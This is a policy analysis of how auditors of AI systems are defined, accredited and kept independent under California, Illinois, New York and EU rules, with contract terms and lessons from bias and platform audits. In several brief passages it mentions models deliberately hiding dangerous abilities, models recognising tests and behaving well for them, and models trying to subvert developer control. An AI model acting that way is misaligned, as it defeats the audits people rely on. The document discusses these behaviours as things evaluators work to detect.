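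The registry will still be useful. Buyers can look up the accreditations a firm claims and check them with the accrediting bodies. Rivals and researchers can compare firms' procedures, except for any trade secrets the firms redact. The best information may come from the auditors' own staff, who know when a colleague has signed off on tests that nobody ran. Under the Act, auditors may not stop employees from reporting violations or punish them for it. However, the agency doesn't have to publish misconduct reports, so an auditor's registry entry may not show complaints against it.

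The agency could also strengthen the system by requiring an examination or a record of supervised work, because it may adopt regulations and further professional standards, including standards of competence. Without such rules, the registry will only list who an auditor is and what it claims, much as a good website would, although the state can act if the claims are false.

### Designation under SB 813

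SB 813 offers something closer to proof of competence, because the Government Operations Agency must decide whether each applicant qualifies as an independent verification organisation. The agency must publish its application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. The bill text on GovBuddy requires applicants to submit their qualifications, their proposed benchmarks and methods, information that addresses the criteria, and any documents the agency needs to check the application.

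The difficulty of getting designated will depend on how the agency tests applicants' expertise and independence. It could read the documents and approve any applicant whose staff have impressive CVs. Or it could give each applicant a model that has been trained by its developer to hide a dangerous ability, and see which applicants find that ability. Buyers would learn much more from the second approach, but the agency would need its own specialists to design the test and mark the results.

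The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. When writing them, it must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence. This list is better than the entrance criteria in one respect, because it covers how the organisation has behaved.

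Each IVO reports to the agency and the legislature once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes to its application and any relevant changes to its governance or funding. It doesn't have to include how many assessments the IVO carried out, in how many it found serious problems, or whether a model it had approved later caused harm. Legislators will therefore learn little from the report about how well the IVO works.

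AB 1405 sets rules of conduct, but SB 813 mostly directs an agency to find or write criteria for organisations that nobody has to hire. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office called the two Acts the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, which is generous. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, more accurately described the framework to CIO Dive as a first step towards a more complex system with more required or expected audits.

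The first Illinois auditors will probably start work with neither an IVO designation nor an AB 1405 registration from California. The Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for publishing the IVO criteria. SB 813 sets no date for the first designation, and AB 1405's registry may not open until 1 January 2029. According to Stan, the six companies in the White House accord are due to hire their auditors before the Illinois duty begins.

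Illinois doesn't require either California credential, so the lack of one won't make an audit unlawful. But a developer choosing an auditor in 2027 can't use California's lists to narrow its choices. It could follow the agency's working groups, which must seek outside views on the criteria, and it could ask candidates to meet any draft criteria that are released.

### Borrowing the accountants' rules

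AB 1405 deems licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules to meet its standards of independence and competence. It also deems their reports adequate if the reports cover the required subjects. Accountants must still register, pay the fee and show their number in advertisements.

The case for this exemption is that accountants already have most of the safeguards AI auditing lacks. They pass an examination, work under supervision before they are licensed, keep records that another accountant can review, and answer to a board that can revoke their licences. Building the same system for AI auditors would take a state years and might subject accounting firms to two conflicting sets of rules.

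Even opponents of AB 1405 described a proper auditor in similar terms. In a 2025 letter quoted in GovBuddy's file on SB 813, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked for "standards-bound professionals" with certified expertise, a duty of confidentiality, and legal consequences for misconduct. Accountants meet most of that description, but their certification doesn't cover AI.

The national accountancy examination covers auditing, financial accounting, tax and one subject of the candidate's choice, which can be information systems. A candidate can pass without knowing how to test a language model. The attestation standards require the team to be competent for the particular job, and accountants can bring in specialists. But an accountant who knows little about AI has to judge whether the specialist is competent, and the licence is no evidence that they can.

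The exemption may also be wider than legislators intended. Accountants automatically satisfy any further professional standards that the agency adopts. If California adopted an AI examination as one of these standards in 2030, a specialist testing firm would have to pass it, while an accounting firm could apparently claim to have met the requirement already. The agency might be able to prevent this by using its general power to make regulations, but accountants would have a reasonable argument against that.

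Complaints against accountants are also handled differently. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the Act, it must notify the Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board can recognise a missing signature or a hidden loan, but it will need outside help to judge whether an auditor should have noticed that a test for biological weapons risk was too easy.

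The exemption makes most sense for audits of records and approvals, where accountants' training applies directly. For audits that depend on the quality of model tests, California should require an accounting firm to name a qualified AI specialist on the team, as it could for any other auditor.

### What formal accreditation covers

Two systems check assessors of AI before they start work. Audit firms may cite either as proof of qualification, but neither shows that a firm can audit a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

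The EU's AI Act relies on "notified bodies", organisations that a member state has approved to assess certain AI systems before they go on sale. A national authority examines each applicant's competence, independence, security and insurance, and continues to monitor it after approval. A notified body can't assess systems it helped to design, or sell consultancy that would compromise its judgment.

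Notified bodies assess some of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, particularly when the provider hasn't fully applied the relevant EU standards. Notified bodies can also assess AI that performs a safety function in products that already need outside approval, such as lifts. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system. General-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act, which the EU's AI Office enforces without notified bodies. A body approved to assess facial recognition has shown that it can measure how often a system confuses two people, but it hasn't had to show that it can test whether a chatbot could help someone grow a virus.

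ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, covers a different job, that of certifying how companies manage AI. A company that develops or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI through policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. A certification body audits the company and issues a certificate if it complies. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks the certification body against ISO/IEC 42006, including whether its auditors know enough about AI.

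Accreditation under this standard is good evidence that a firm can audit how an organisation manages AI, and that an outsider has examined the firm's impartiality. Both are useful in an Illinois audit. But the certificate that an accredited firm issues covers a developer's management system, not its models. A developer could record a cyber risk, have the right executive accept it and release the model. It might still keep its certificate because it had followed its process. The auditor would need different skills to judge whether the developer's cyber tests had understated the risk.

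| Credential | What somebody checks beforehand | Evidence of skill at testing dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 registration | Nothing beyond the required filing and fee | None |
| SB 813 designation | Qualifications, methods and independence, under criteria due by 2028 | Depends on the criteria |
| Accountancy licence | Education, experience and an examination in accounting and auditing | None |
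| EU notified body status | Competence and independence for particular high-risk systems | None for general-purpose models |
| ISO/IEC 42006 accreditation | Competence and impartiality in certifying AI management systems | None |

A buyer that pairs an accredited certification body with a specialist evaluator could at least limit its own checks to the evaluator's technical record.

### Private credentials

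Private organisations are trying to provide the missing credentials. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a certificate in AI auditing to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. The certificate is awarded to individuals, so one certified employee doesn't show that the rest of a firm's team is qualified. The exam is also general, so a candidate could do well without ever having tried to get dangerous information out of a model.

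The AICPA has joined with AIUC, a company that sets standards for AI agents and arranges insurance for them. According to Desai, their scheme combines a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants report on a technology company's controls over matters such as data security, with certification under AIUC's own standard. Certification involves technical tests of the AI agents every quarter. This improves on an annual audit, since a developer may change its product many times in a year. But the certificate covers the product and the company that sells it, and doesn't license the auditor. Desai accepts that assessors must still prove their own expertise and independence.

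Auditors have also formed professional associations. *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025) describes the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, whose members come from industry, academia and civil society. Shea Brown, a founding member who testified in favour of AB 1405, runs BABL AI, which audits and certifies AI systems, advises on responsible AI and sells online courses. The association's founders have an obvious interest in requirements that they already meet and can teach, although many professions began with practitioners writing their own standards because nobody else understood the work.

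Auditors who want official standards often argue that careful firms can't survive without them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from within the industry, makes this point about the White House accord. A careful firm might quote $800,000 to sample records and rerun the developer's most important tests, while a careless one might quote $200,000 to read the policies and interview some managers. If both reports conclude that the developer has substantially complied, and customers can't tell the reports apart, the developer has little reason to pay four times as much. Auditors have an interest in making this argument, but it is correct, and it explains why a private credential helps only if a careless firm would fail to get it.

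### An oversight board for AI auditors

Accountants faced this problem after the Enron scandal. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register the auditors of listed companies, inspect their work and discipline them. Inspections matter most because inspectors can open the files of a finished audit and check whether the auditor did the work the report implies. AI auditors have no equivalent body, but several proposals would move toward one.

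The most ambitious proposal is the federal Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the analysis in GovBuddy's file, it would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organisations, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review the results of their audits, and suspend or revoke licences. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed organisation every six months. If enacted, it would settle who qualifies much more firmly than either California law does.

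Other proposals have asked for less. A 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended that government work with outside groups on certifications for auditors. According to a July 2025 CalMatters analysis, the report also suggested that auditors who can't yet rely on agreed standards should show their work so others can evaluate it. Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposed setting published standards for evaluators and exploring a licensing system for them.

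In California, the July 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits, decide when auditors should lose their registration, and set the criteria for IVOs. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked that a standing body could update technical rules that would soon go out of date in a statute. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't understand healthcare, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. That was a fair criticism of a commission working alone, but a commission can hire staff and consult experts, as most regulators do. The final law dropped the commission and gave a smaller version of its job to the Government Operations Agency, with help from working groups.

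Cost was a problem even for a simple list. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year for the website, staff, complaint handling, and enforcement, according to the August 2025 analysis at CalMatters. The estimate doesn't apply directly to the enacted law, which covers different audits and gives the agency different duties. But the earlier version also lacked examinations and routine inspections, so an oversight board that conducted them would probably cost more.

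Who pays for a board that inspects audits of frontier developers matters more than its total cost. If 50 auditors shared the estimated cost equally, each would owe between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, which could drive out the small specialists the market needs. With 500 auditors, the fee would fall to between $10,000 and $20,000. If ten large AI developers paid instead, each would owe at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. The board should therefore charge the developers.

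Industry capture of a board is harder to prevent. A board needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them have worked for a developer, work for an auditor, or hope to do either. Two of the seven seats on California's abandoned commission would have gone to businesses that develop or use AI. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Competitors may expose one another's self-serving arguments, but they all benefit if audits are easy to pass.

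Congress allowed only two of the accounting board's five members to be accountants, yet KPMG still obtained confidential information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. The information came from former board employees KPMG had hired and from a contact who still worked at the board. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating by its staff on internal training exams. An AI board would recruit from an even smaller pool, so it would need its own cooling-off rules and should choose audits for inspection at short notice.

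Trade associations also argue that it is too early for such measures. According to Xinhua, the Business Software Alliance told California that national and international standards were still developing and that a separate state system could add to the confusion. TechNet, another trade group, pointed to different schemes under way in Ohio and Connecticut. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies preferred to encourage voluntary assessments until there were enough standards and qualified people.

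Waiting to set standards makes sense for technical methods. If a board had fixed a list of approved tests in 2024, auditors might still be running tests that every new model passes, or that models can recognise and behave well for. But the case for waiting is much weaker for rules that don't depend on the technology. An auditor should disclose who pays it, keep its working papers and lose its status if it lies, whatever the best test for cyber risk turns out to be next year. Waiting also discourages firms from becoming qualified, because few will invest in it until they know what qualification will involve.

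A board could start by inspecting a few finished audits each year and publishing the mistakes it finds, without approving auditors in advance. That would need fewer staff than a licensing system and would give the board evidence about which qualifications predict good work. Illinois will have its first audit reports to inspect by early 2029.

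## Keeping the auditor independent during the audit

Even an honest auditor that passes every check on money, earlier work and competence can lose its independence during the audit if the audited company controls what it sees, how it tests or what it publishes. Suppose a developer had 12 safety incidents last year and broke its own procedures in four of them. If it hands over only the other eight files, the auditor will conclude that the developer followed its procedures in 100% of incidents, when the true figure was 67%. The developer could instead hand over all 12 files but insist that the auditor check only whether the forms were complete. Or it could let the auditor find all four failures, then remove them from the published report.

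Europe, Illinois and California protect auditors from this to very different degrees.

| | Digital Services Act | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Data, premises, staff, systems and contractors | "Materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents | No right of access |
| Interference by the company | Expressly banned | No specific rule | No rule for the company; auditor must use independent judgment |
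| Limits on the audit | Report must explain what the auditor couldn't assess | Report must describe the method and the information reviewed | Report must describe gaps in evidence and access |
| Who publishes the report | The platform | The developer | Nobody has to |
| Declaration of interests | Required | Audit staff's conflicts and the firm's procedures | No specific rule |

### What the auditor sees

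Article 37, which Prighter reproduces, requires a platform to give the auditor access to its data and premises, answer oral and written questions, and refrain from "hampering, unduly influencing or undermining" the audit. The European Commission's delegated regulation also requires the platform, before any testing begins, to describe its internal controls, with present and past measurements, and to explain who makes decisions and how its algorithms interact. The auditor can then ask for more at any time, including personal data, access to test environments and records that contractors hold.

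The auditor must also assess whether the platform cooperated with the current audit. A negative conclusion on any one legal duty makes the overall opinion on those duties negative, so a platform that hides records could fail the audit for that alone. But the auditor would have to accuse a client that will choose next year's auditor, and some platforms' auditors have had limited access despite these rules.

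In Illinois, the auditor can see the unredacted version of anything the developer publishes under the Act, so it can check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a failure. However, the Act grants access to "materials", which most naturally means documents and records. It doesn't expressly let the auditor interview employees, enter the developer's offices or test a model. An auditor could reasonably argue that it can't assess internal controls in detail without talking to the people who operate them, but it would be better to settle this in the contract.

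AB 1405 gives the auditor no right of access. That is reasonable in a law that doesn't require audits, but it leaves a California auditor with only the access it negotiates.

The timing of the auditor's access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release misses risks that arise earlier, when the developer is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from deeper access, but the argument is sound. It applies to Illinois audits because developers' frameworks there must cover the internal use of models.

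Some developers have begun to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI has agreed to pilots with four organisations. One of these is Apollo Research. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control.

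*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the pilots but argued that they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The criticism is fair, although limited access can be enough to answer a limited question. Limited access threatens the evaluator's independence if the company can narrow it further after the evaluator finds something.

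Auditors learn little from access to staff who are afraid to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information, and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

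### How the auditor tests

Under recital 11 of the Commission's regulation, platforms should avoid contractual incentives and any guidance or limits on the auditor's choice of procedures, tests or conclusions. This is the clearest statement of non-interference in any of these laws. Under the binding articles, the auditor must choose its samples and write its report without interference. It must also design its methods before it starts and describe any later changes in the report, so that readers can question a change such as cutting 500 planned test accounts to 50 halfway through the audit.

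The platform still has some influence over the standard it has to meet. Under recital 22, the auditor draws up its methods alone but bases the audit criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor compliance. Suppose a platform aims to review 90% of reports of illegal content within seven days, and manages 93%. The auditor thinks that threats of violence need a review within a day, and finds that only half are reviewed that quickly. If the auditor accepts that the platform complied according to its own benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments", with the problem with threats included as a comment.

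Starting with the company's benchmarks makes sense because the Digital Services Act uses words such as "timely" without giving a number of days, and it would be unfair to fail a platform for missing a target that the auditor set afterwards. The auditor also has more freedom on the most important duties. When it audits how the platform reduces risks to society, it must judge for itself whether the measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. For other duties, an auditor should print the benchmark next to the result so readers can see how demanding the target was.

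Illinois developers have even more control over the standard, because they write the safety framework that the audit centres on. The Act also has no express rule against developers steering the auditor's methods. To resist such steering, an auditor would have to rely on the requirements that the audit be "independent" and follow generally accepted auditing standards.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

An Illinois developer can restrict the auditor's notes, require the auditor to read materials on site, forbid the auditor from copying, keeping or removing them, and require a confidentiality agreement. These restrictions must serve to protect the developer's confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety.

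There is a strong case for these restrictions. A complete audit file on a frontier developer might show which safeguards fail, how the company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and which questions best reveal a model's knowledge of weapons. An attacker could get all of this by stealing one laptop. The auditor may also soon work for a rival, and even an honest person can't forget a clever training method. Secrecy can also improve an audit, since engineers will probably be more candid with someone who won't publish their words.

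Secrecy protects embarrassing mistakes as well as dangerous information, and the developer usually decides which information is dangerous. An auditor who can't take notes has to compare dozens of release decisions from memory. Without notes, the auditor also can't prove what a file used to contain if the developer later changes it, and nobody else can check the auditor's work. The public would then have to trust an unsupported conclusion from a firm that the developer chose and paid.

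The risk of leaks is a good reason to restrict what information leaves the company, but a much weaker one for restricting what the auditor sees inside it. Anthropic takes roughly this view. It won't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, also argues that working inside a company can combine deeper access with stronger security.

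This arrangement makes outsiders more dependent on the auditor, so the auditor needs good records, and a complete ban on notes goes too far. The auditor could keep its notes at the developer's office, in an encrypted store that the developer can't open. It could also take away a "hash" of each important file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The code reveals practically nothing about the file, but it would no longer match if anyone edited the file.

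The European law requires auditors to keep a platform's information confidential even after the audit ends, but it usefully adds, in the text on Prighter, that this duty must not "adversely affect the performance of the audits". Illinois has no such clause, though an auditor could still argue that security rules breach its right of access if they make the audit impossible.

An earlier version of California's AB 1405, posted on CalMatters, would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The enacted text omits this rule and leaves confidentiality to contracts and other laws. The Act's whistleblower protection covers an auditor's employee who reports that the auditor broke the Act, for instance by hiding a gap in the evidence. It doesn't expressly cover an employee who reports the developer's misconduct, and it doesn't protect the audit firm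 from a developer's lawsuit.

### Who redacts and who publishes

Under all three laws, the company receives the full report. In Europe, regulators receive it too. Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to publish the report within three months of receiving it. The platform may remove confidential information or details that would weaken its security from the published version, but it must send regulators the complete report with its reasons for each removal. Regulators can then check whether the platform removed a trade secret or an unfavorable finding.

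An Illinois developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and a "high-level summary" of the findings. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing what it removed. The developer is required to send only the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and it can make the same redactions if they ask for access to the report. The two offices may therefore be unable to check whether a redaction was proper.

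Under the Act, any unredacted reports that officials hold are exempt from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected them to obtain some, perhaps through investigations. Sending the attorney general every report in full would be simpler, and the exemption already reduces the risk of disclosure.

The developer also has some control over when the 30 days begin, because they run from the day it receives the report. If it dislikes a draft, it can delay the final version by repeatedly asking for corrections. It has less freedom with the summary, because it could face a penalty for a materially misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

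AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the audited company. A company could commission two audits, publish the more favorable report and withhold the other. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting evidence for 10 years, so an investigator might eventually find the withheld report, but customers wouldn't know to look for it.

The declarations of interests also differ. Under the European template, the auditor must provide a declaration, the name and role of each team member, documents showing that it is eligible, and any independence standards it follows. If the same firm did the previous audit, it must also explain how it stayed objective, because each new audit checks whether the last one met the rules. Illinois's disclosure rule is narrower, and AB 1405 requires only a signed statement that the audit followed the Act.

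A useful declaration should cover the firm as well as its staff. It should list shareholdings, the client's share of the firm's income, and earlier contracts, former jobs or current job talks with the client, and state "none" where there is nothing to declare. The auditor should sign it at the start and end of the audit, because someone can buy shares or receive a job offer in between.

### Terms to look for in the contract

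Many of these gaps are ones that a contract can fill. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is a good starting point. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from its demands for secure funding and deep access. But it would also restrict them, since evaluators couldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. A buyer or regulator should look for the following terms:

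- Scope: the contract lists the duties, models and dates that the audit covers. The report discloses any later change, as the European rules already require.
- Access: the contract names the systems, records and staff that the auditor can reach, and sets a deadline for each request, such as five working days. The auditor can interview employees without a manager present and take disputes straight to the board. The company promises not to punish anyone for answering honestly.
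- Methods: the auditor chooses the samples and tests. The company can object to a test only in writing and on security or safety grounds, and the report records the objection.
- Limits: the auditor can publish what it asked for, what it received and what it couldn't assess, even if some findings stay confidential. Apollo obtained a right of this kind from OpenAI and calls it "meta-transparency".
- Publication: the company has a fixed period, perhaps 15 working days, to correct facts and propose redactions on listed grounds. An independent person settles disagreements, and the auditor approves any summary that uses its name.
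- Retaliation: the company can't sue the auditor or withdraw promised funding because of an unflattering conclusion that the auditor reached by reasonable methods.

An evaluator can make these terms more effective by publishing them before starting work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what the evaluator will examine in a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, what it expects to publish and the conditions its staff will work under. Readers can compare the eventual report with the plan and ask about anything missing.

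A company should be able to dismiss an auditor for leaking its data or repeatedly missing deadlines, but not for being about to report a failure. The contract's termination clause should list the permitted reasons and let the auditor explain its departure to the board and the regulator. A listed company in the United States that changes its financial auditor must disclose recent disagreements and ask the old auditor for a public letter stating whether it agrees with that account. SB 315 has no similar rule in its audit clause, so a developer could dismiss a critical auditor, hire a more lenient one and publish only the second firm's report.

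Payment should be due when the auditor delivers the signed report, whatever it concludes, even if the auditor couldn't reach a conclusion because the company withheld evidence. Some commercial contracts make the last payment depend on the client's "acceptance" of the work. If a third of a $600,000 fee were due on acceptance, the client could hold back $200,000 until the auditor softened a finding, which would defeat the purpose of a ban on contingent fees. If the company ends the contract early, it should pay for all the work done so far.

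## What New York's bias audits and the EU's platform audits show

Two of these definitions have been in use long enough to have a record. New York employers have needed independent auditors for their hiring tools since July 2023, and by December 2026 the largest online platforms were publishing their third round of EU audits. Both regimes have disappointed the researchers who studied them. But some of the failures happened because the law covered too few companies or nobody enforced it, and no definition of an auditor would have prevented those.

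### How New York settled on its definition

New York's 2021 law called for an "independent auditor" without defining the term, so the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to define it. Its first proposed rule, in September 2022, excluded only people involved in using or developing the tool. A vendor couldn't audit its own software, but the draft didn't make clear whether the vendor could commission an audit and give the result to its customers. The draft also set no limits on financial ties, so a firm that owned a tenth of the vendor could apparently have audited the tool if the firm hadn't worked on it.

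In December 2022 the department proposed a longer version, which became the final rule in April 2023. It added the test of impartial judgment and the bans on employment and financial ties, and it extended the original exclusion to people who had distributed the tool or worked on it in the past. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that, under the department's guidance, vendors may arrange independent audits for their own purposes, but the legal duty stays with the employer.

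Groves and colleagues also read the 46 public comments from the last round of consultation, in January 2023. One hiring platform wanted the city to accept audits by an internal team instead of an independent auditor. Firms that sell audits, which had a commercial interest in the requirement, argued for independence. The department kept the independence requirement but never added a test of auditors' competence.

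### What the auditors reported

Groves and colleagues invited 42 auditors and other experts and interviewed 17 of them between July 2023 and January 2024. Some firms that had published audits declined to take part, so the sample may not be typical. But several interviewees described practices that reflect badly on their own industry, which makes those accounts more believable.

The interviewees didn't agree on what an auditor does. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Others prepared a company's data for an audit, advised on how to reduce bias, or certified that somebody else had done the audit properly, and some firms sold a mixture of these services. Two interviewees thought that auditors shouldn't give advice, and refused to call themselves auditors. Both said that wider advisory work paid better than a yearly audit.

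Many of the interviewees had audited companies they already knew. One argued for more flexibility about independence, because working closely with clients improved the clients' data and therefore the audit. That is probably true, but an auditor who helps improve a client's data can end up reviewing its own work. New York's rule bars anyone who took part in using or developing a tool from auditing it, but a consultant who reorganised an employer's applicant records could argue that they had done neither.

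Some employers had given the audit to another of their own departments, reasoning that it was independent of the department that used the tool. The final rule's definition excludes these auditors because people in both departments work for the employer, but nobody was applying it.

Auditors had more trouble with data. Vendors often hold the records an audit needs, and some were reluctant to release them because of confidentiality agreements or because they feared exposing trade secrets. The law doesn't require vendors to cooperate, so auditors had to persuade them. Interviewees also said that auditors often guessed applicants' race and sex from their names, although the city's rules prohibit this. One client had no records of sex and assumed that half the people were women. If it assumed this about both the applicants and the people selected, the impact ratio would be 1.0, meaning no disparity,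 regardless of whom the tool had selected.

Another interviewee said the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". A competence test would help prevent the use of the invented 50/50 split, since anyone trained in statistics should refuse to use it, but it wouldn't stop a skilled auditor from deliberately picking favorable rows.

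### Few published audits

Before starting the interviews, Groves and colleagues searched for published audits and found 19. Five came from vendors, which had no duty to obtain one. In a more systematic companion study, *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for what a job applicant should be able to find. The students found 18 audit reports, which means fewer than 5% of the employers had posted one, and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool.

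That figure isn't a rate of lawbreaking. The law applies only when a tool replaces human discretion or "substantially assists" it, which, under the city's rules, broadly means that the tool's output counts for more than any other factor or overrides a human decision. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test. An employer that uses software to score 1,000 applicants, then gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight, can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, even if most of the applicants are rejected because of their scores. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

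Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8, regulators' traditional warning level. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that received a ratio of 0.6 also had good reason to reconsider whether the law applied to it and publish nothing. The published audits are therefore the ones employers were content to show, and stricter rules about auditors wouldn't change that.

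### The Comptroller's findings and what changed in 2026

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. They also rechecked 32 published bias audits and found at least 17 problems, where the department's own review had found one.

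The Comptroller called these "potential" violations, and one audit could have several, so they don't show that more than half the audits were unlawful. But the difference between one and 17 is very large for such simple documents. The department didn't use its workbook for enforcing the law or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

The department also relied on complaints, which suits this law badly because applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't complain about it. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI.

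The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Both firms sell compliance advice, so they have a reason to predict stronger enforcement. The city also enacted *Local Law No. 25* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees. In August 2026, a legal briefing by Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed the Comptroller's "significant enforcement gaps" among three developments employers should know about.

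Demonstrations could make a difference, because an official who watches a recruiter use the software can judge whether the law covers it. But these commitments are procedural, and none changes who may be an auditor. A penalty against an employer whose auditor was ineligible would be better evidence that someone now checks auditors' eligibility.

The table separates the failures by their main cause.

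| What went wrong in New York | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Few employers posted audits | Narrow scope, which employers interpret for themselves |
| Vendors were slow to release data | Only the employer has a legal duty |
| Auditors sold advice to the companies they audited | The definition, which restricts only work on the tool |
| Auditors used guessed or invented data | No competence test, and weak enforcement |
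| Employers used their own staff as auditors | Weak enforcement of a clear rule |
| Faulty audits stayed online | Weak enforcement |

Only two of the six have much to do with the definition. Even a perfect definition would have improved only some of the few dozen audits that employers published.

### Who audits the platforms

The European Commission names the platforms that need an audit, so the EU doesn't have New York's problem with scope. Nineteen services went through the first round, and their reports came out in late 2024. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counted 178 obligations, though not all apply to every service.

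*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits. FTI Consulting, which specialises in investigations and disputes, audited X, and Holistic AI, a small AI assurance firm, audited Wikipedia. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the second round. The table covers the services whose auditors are easiest to establish.

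| Service | Auditor in 2024 | Auditor in 2025 | Overall opinion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | EY | EY | None |
| Snapchat | EY | EY | Positive with comments |
| YouTube, Google Search, Pinterest | EY | EY | Negative |
| TikTok | KPMG | KPMG | Negative |
| AliExpress | KPMG | A different firm | Negative |
| LinkedIn, Booking.com, Zalando | Deloitte | Deloitte | Negative |
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | Holistic AI | Negative |
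| X | FTI | BDO | Negative |
| Pornhub | Not yet due | FTI | Negative |

Many of the accounting firms had existing relationships with the platforms, as Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* pointed out. For instance, EY audits the accounts of Alphabet and Meta, and Deloitte audits those of Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. The EU's rules permit this, although a firm could risk losing the financial audit, which is usually a much bigger contract than the platform audit.

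### Strict overall, gentle on the hard questions

Most platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act have ended in a negative overall opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted 23 published reports in the second round, of which 19 were negative. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. For the first round, van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024), who work for KPMG, counted 18 negative reports out of 19, but KPMG's later chart gives 84%, or 16. The earlier count probably treated two reports with no overall opinion as negative.

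The conclusions on each obligation are more informative than the overall opinion, because a single failed obligation makes that opinion negative. By KPMG's count, 72% of these conclusions were positive in the first round and 79% in the second, while the negative share fell from 11% to 6%.

Auditors were toughest on duties they could test by checking facts. The law requires platforms to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content and how to appeal. In 2025, 43% of the conclusions on this duty were negative. Auditors can easily test it by taking a sample of reports and checking who got a reply and when.

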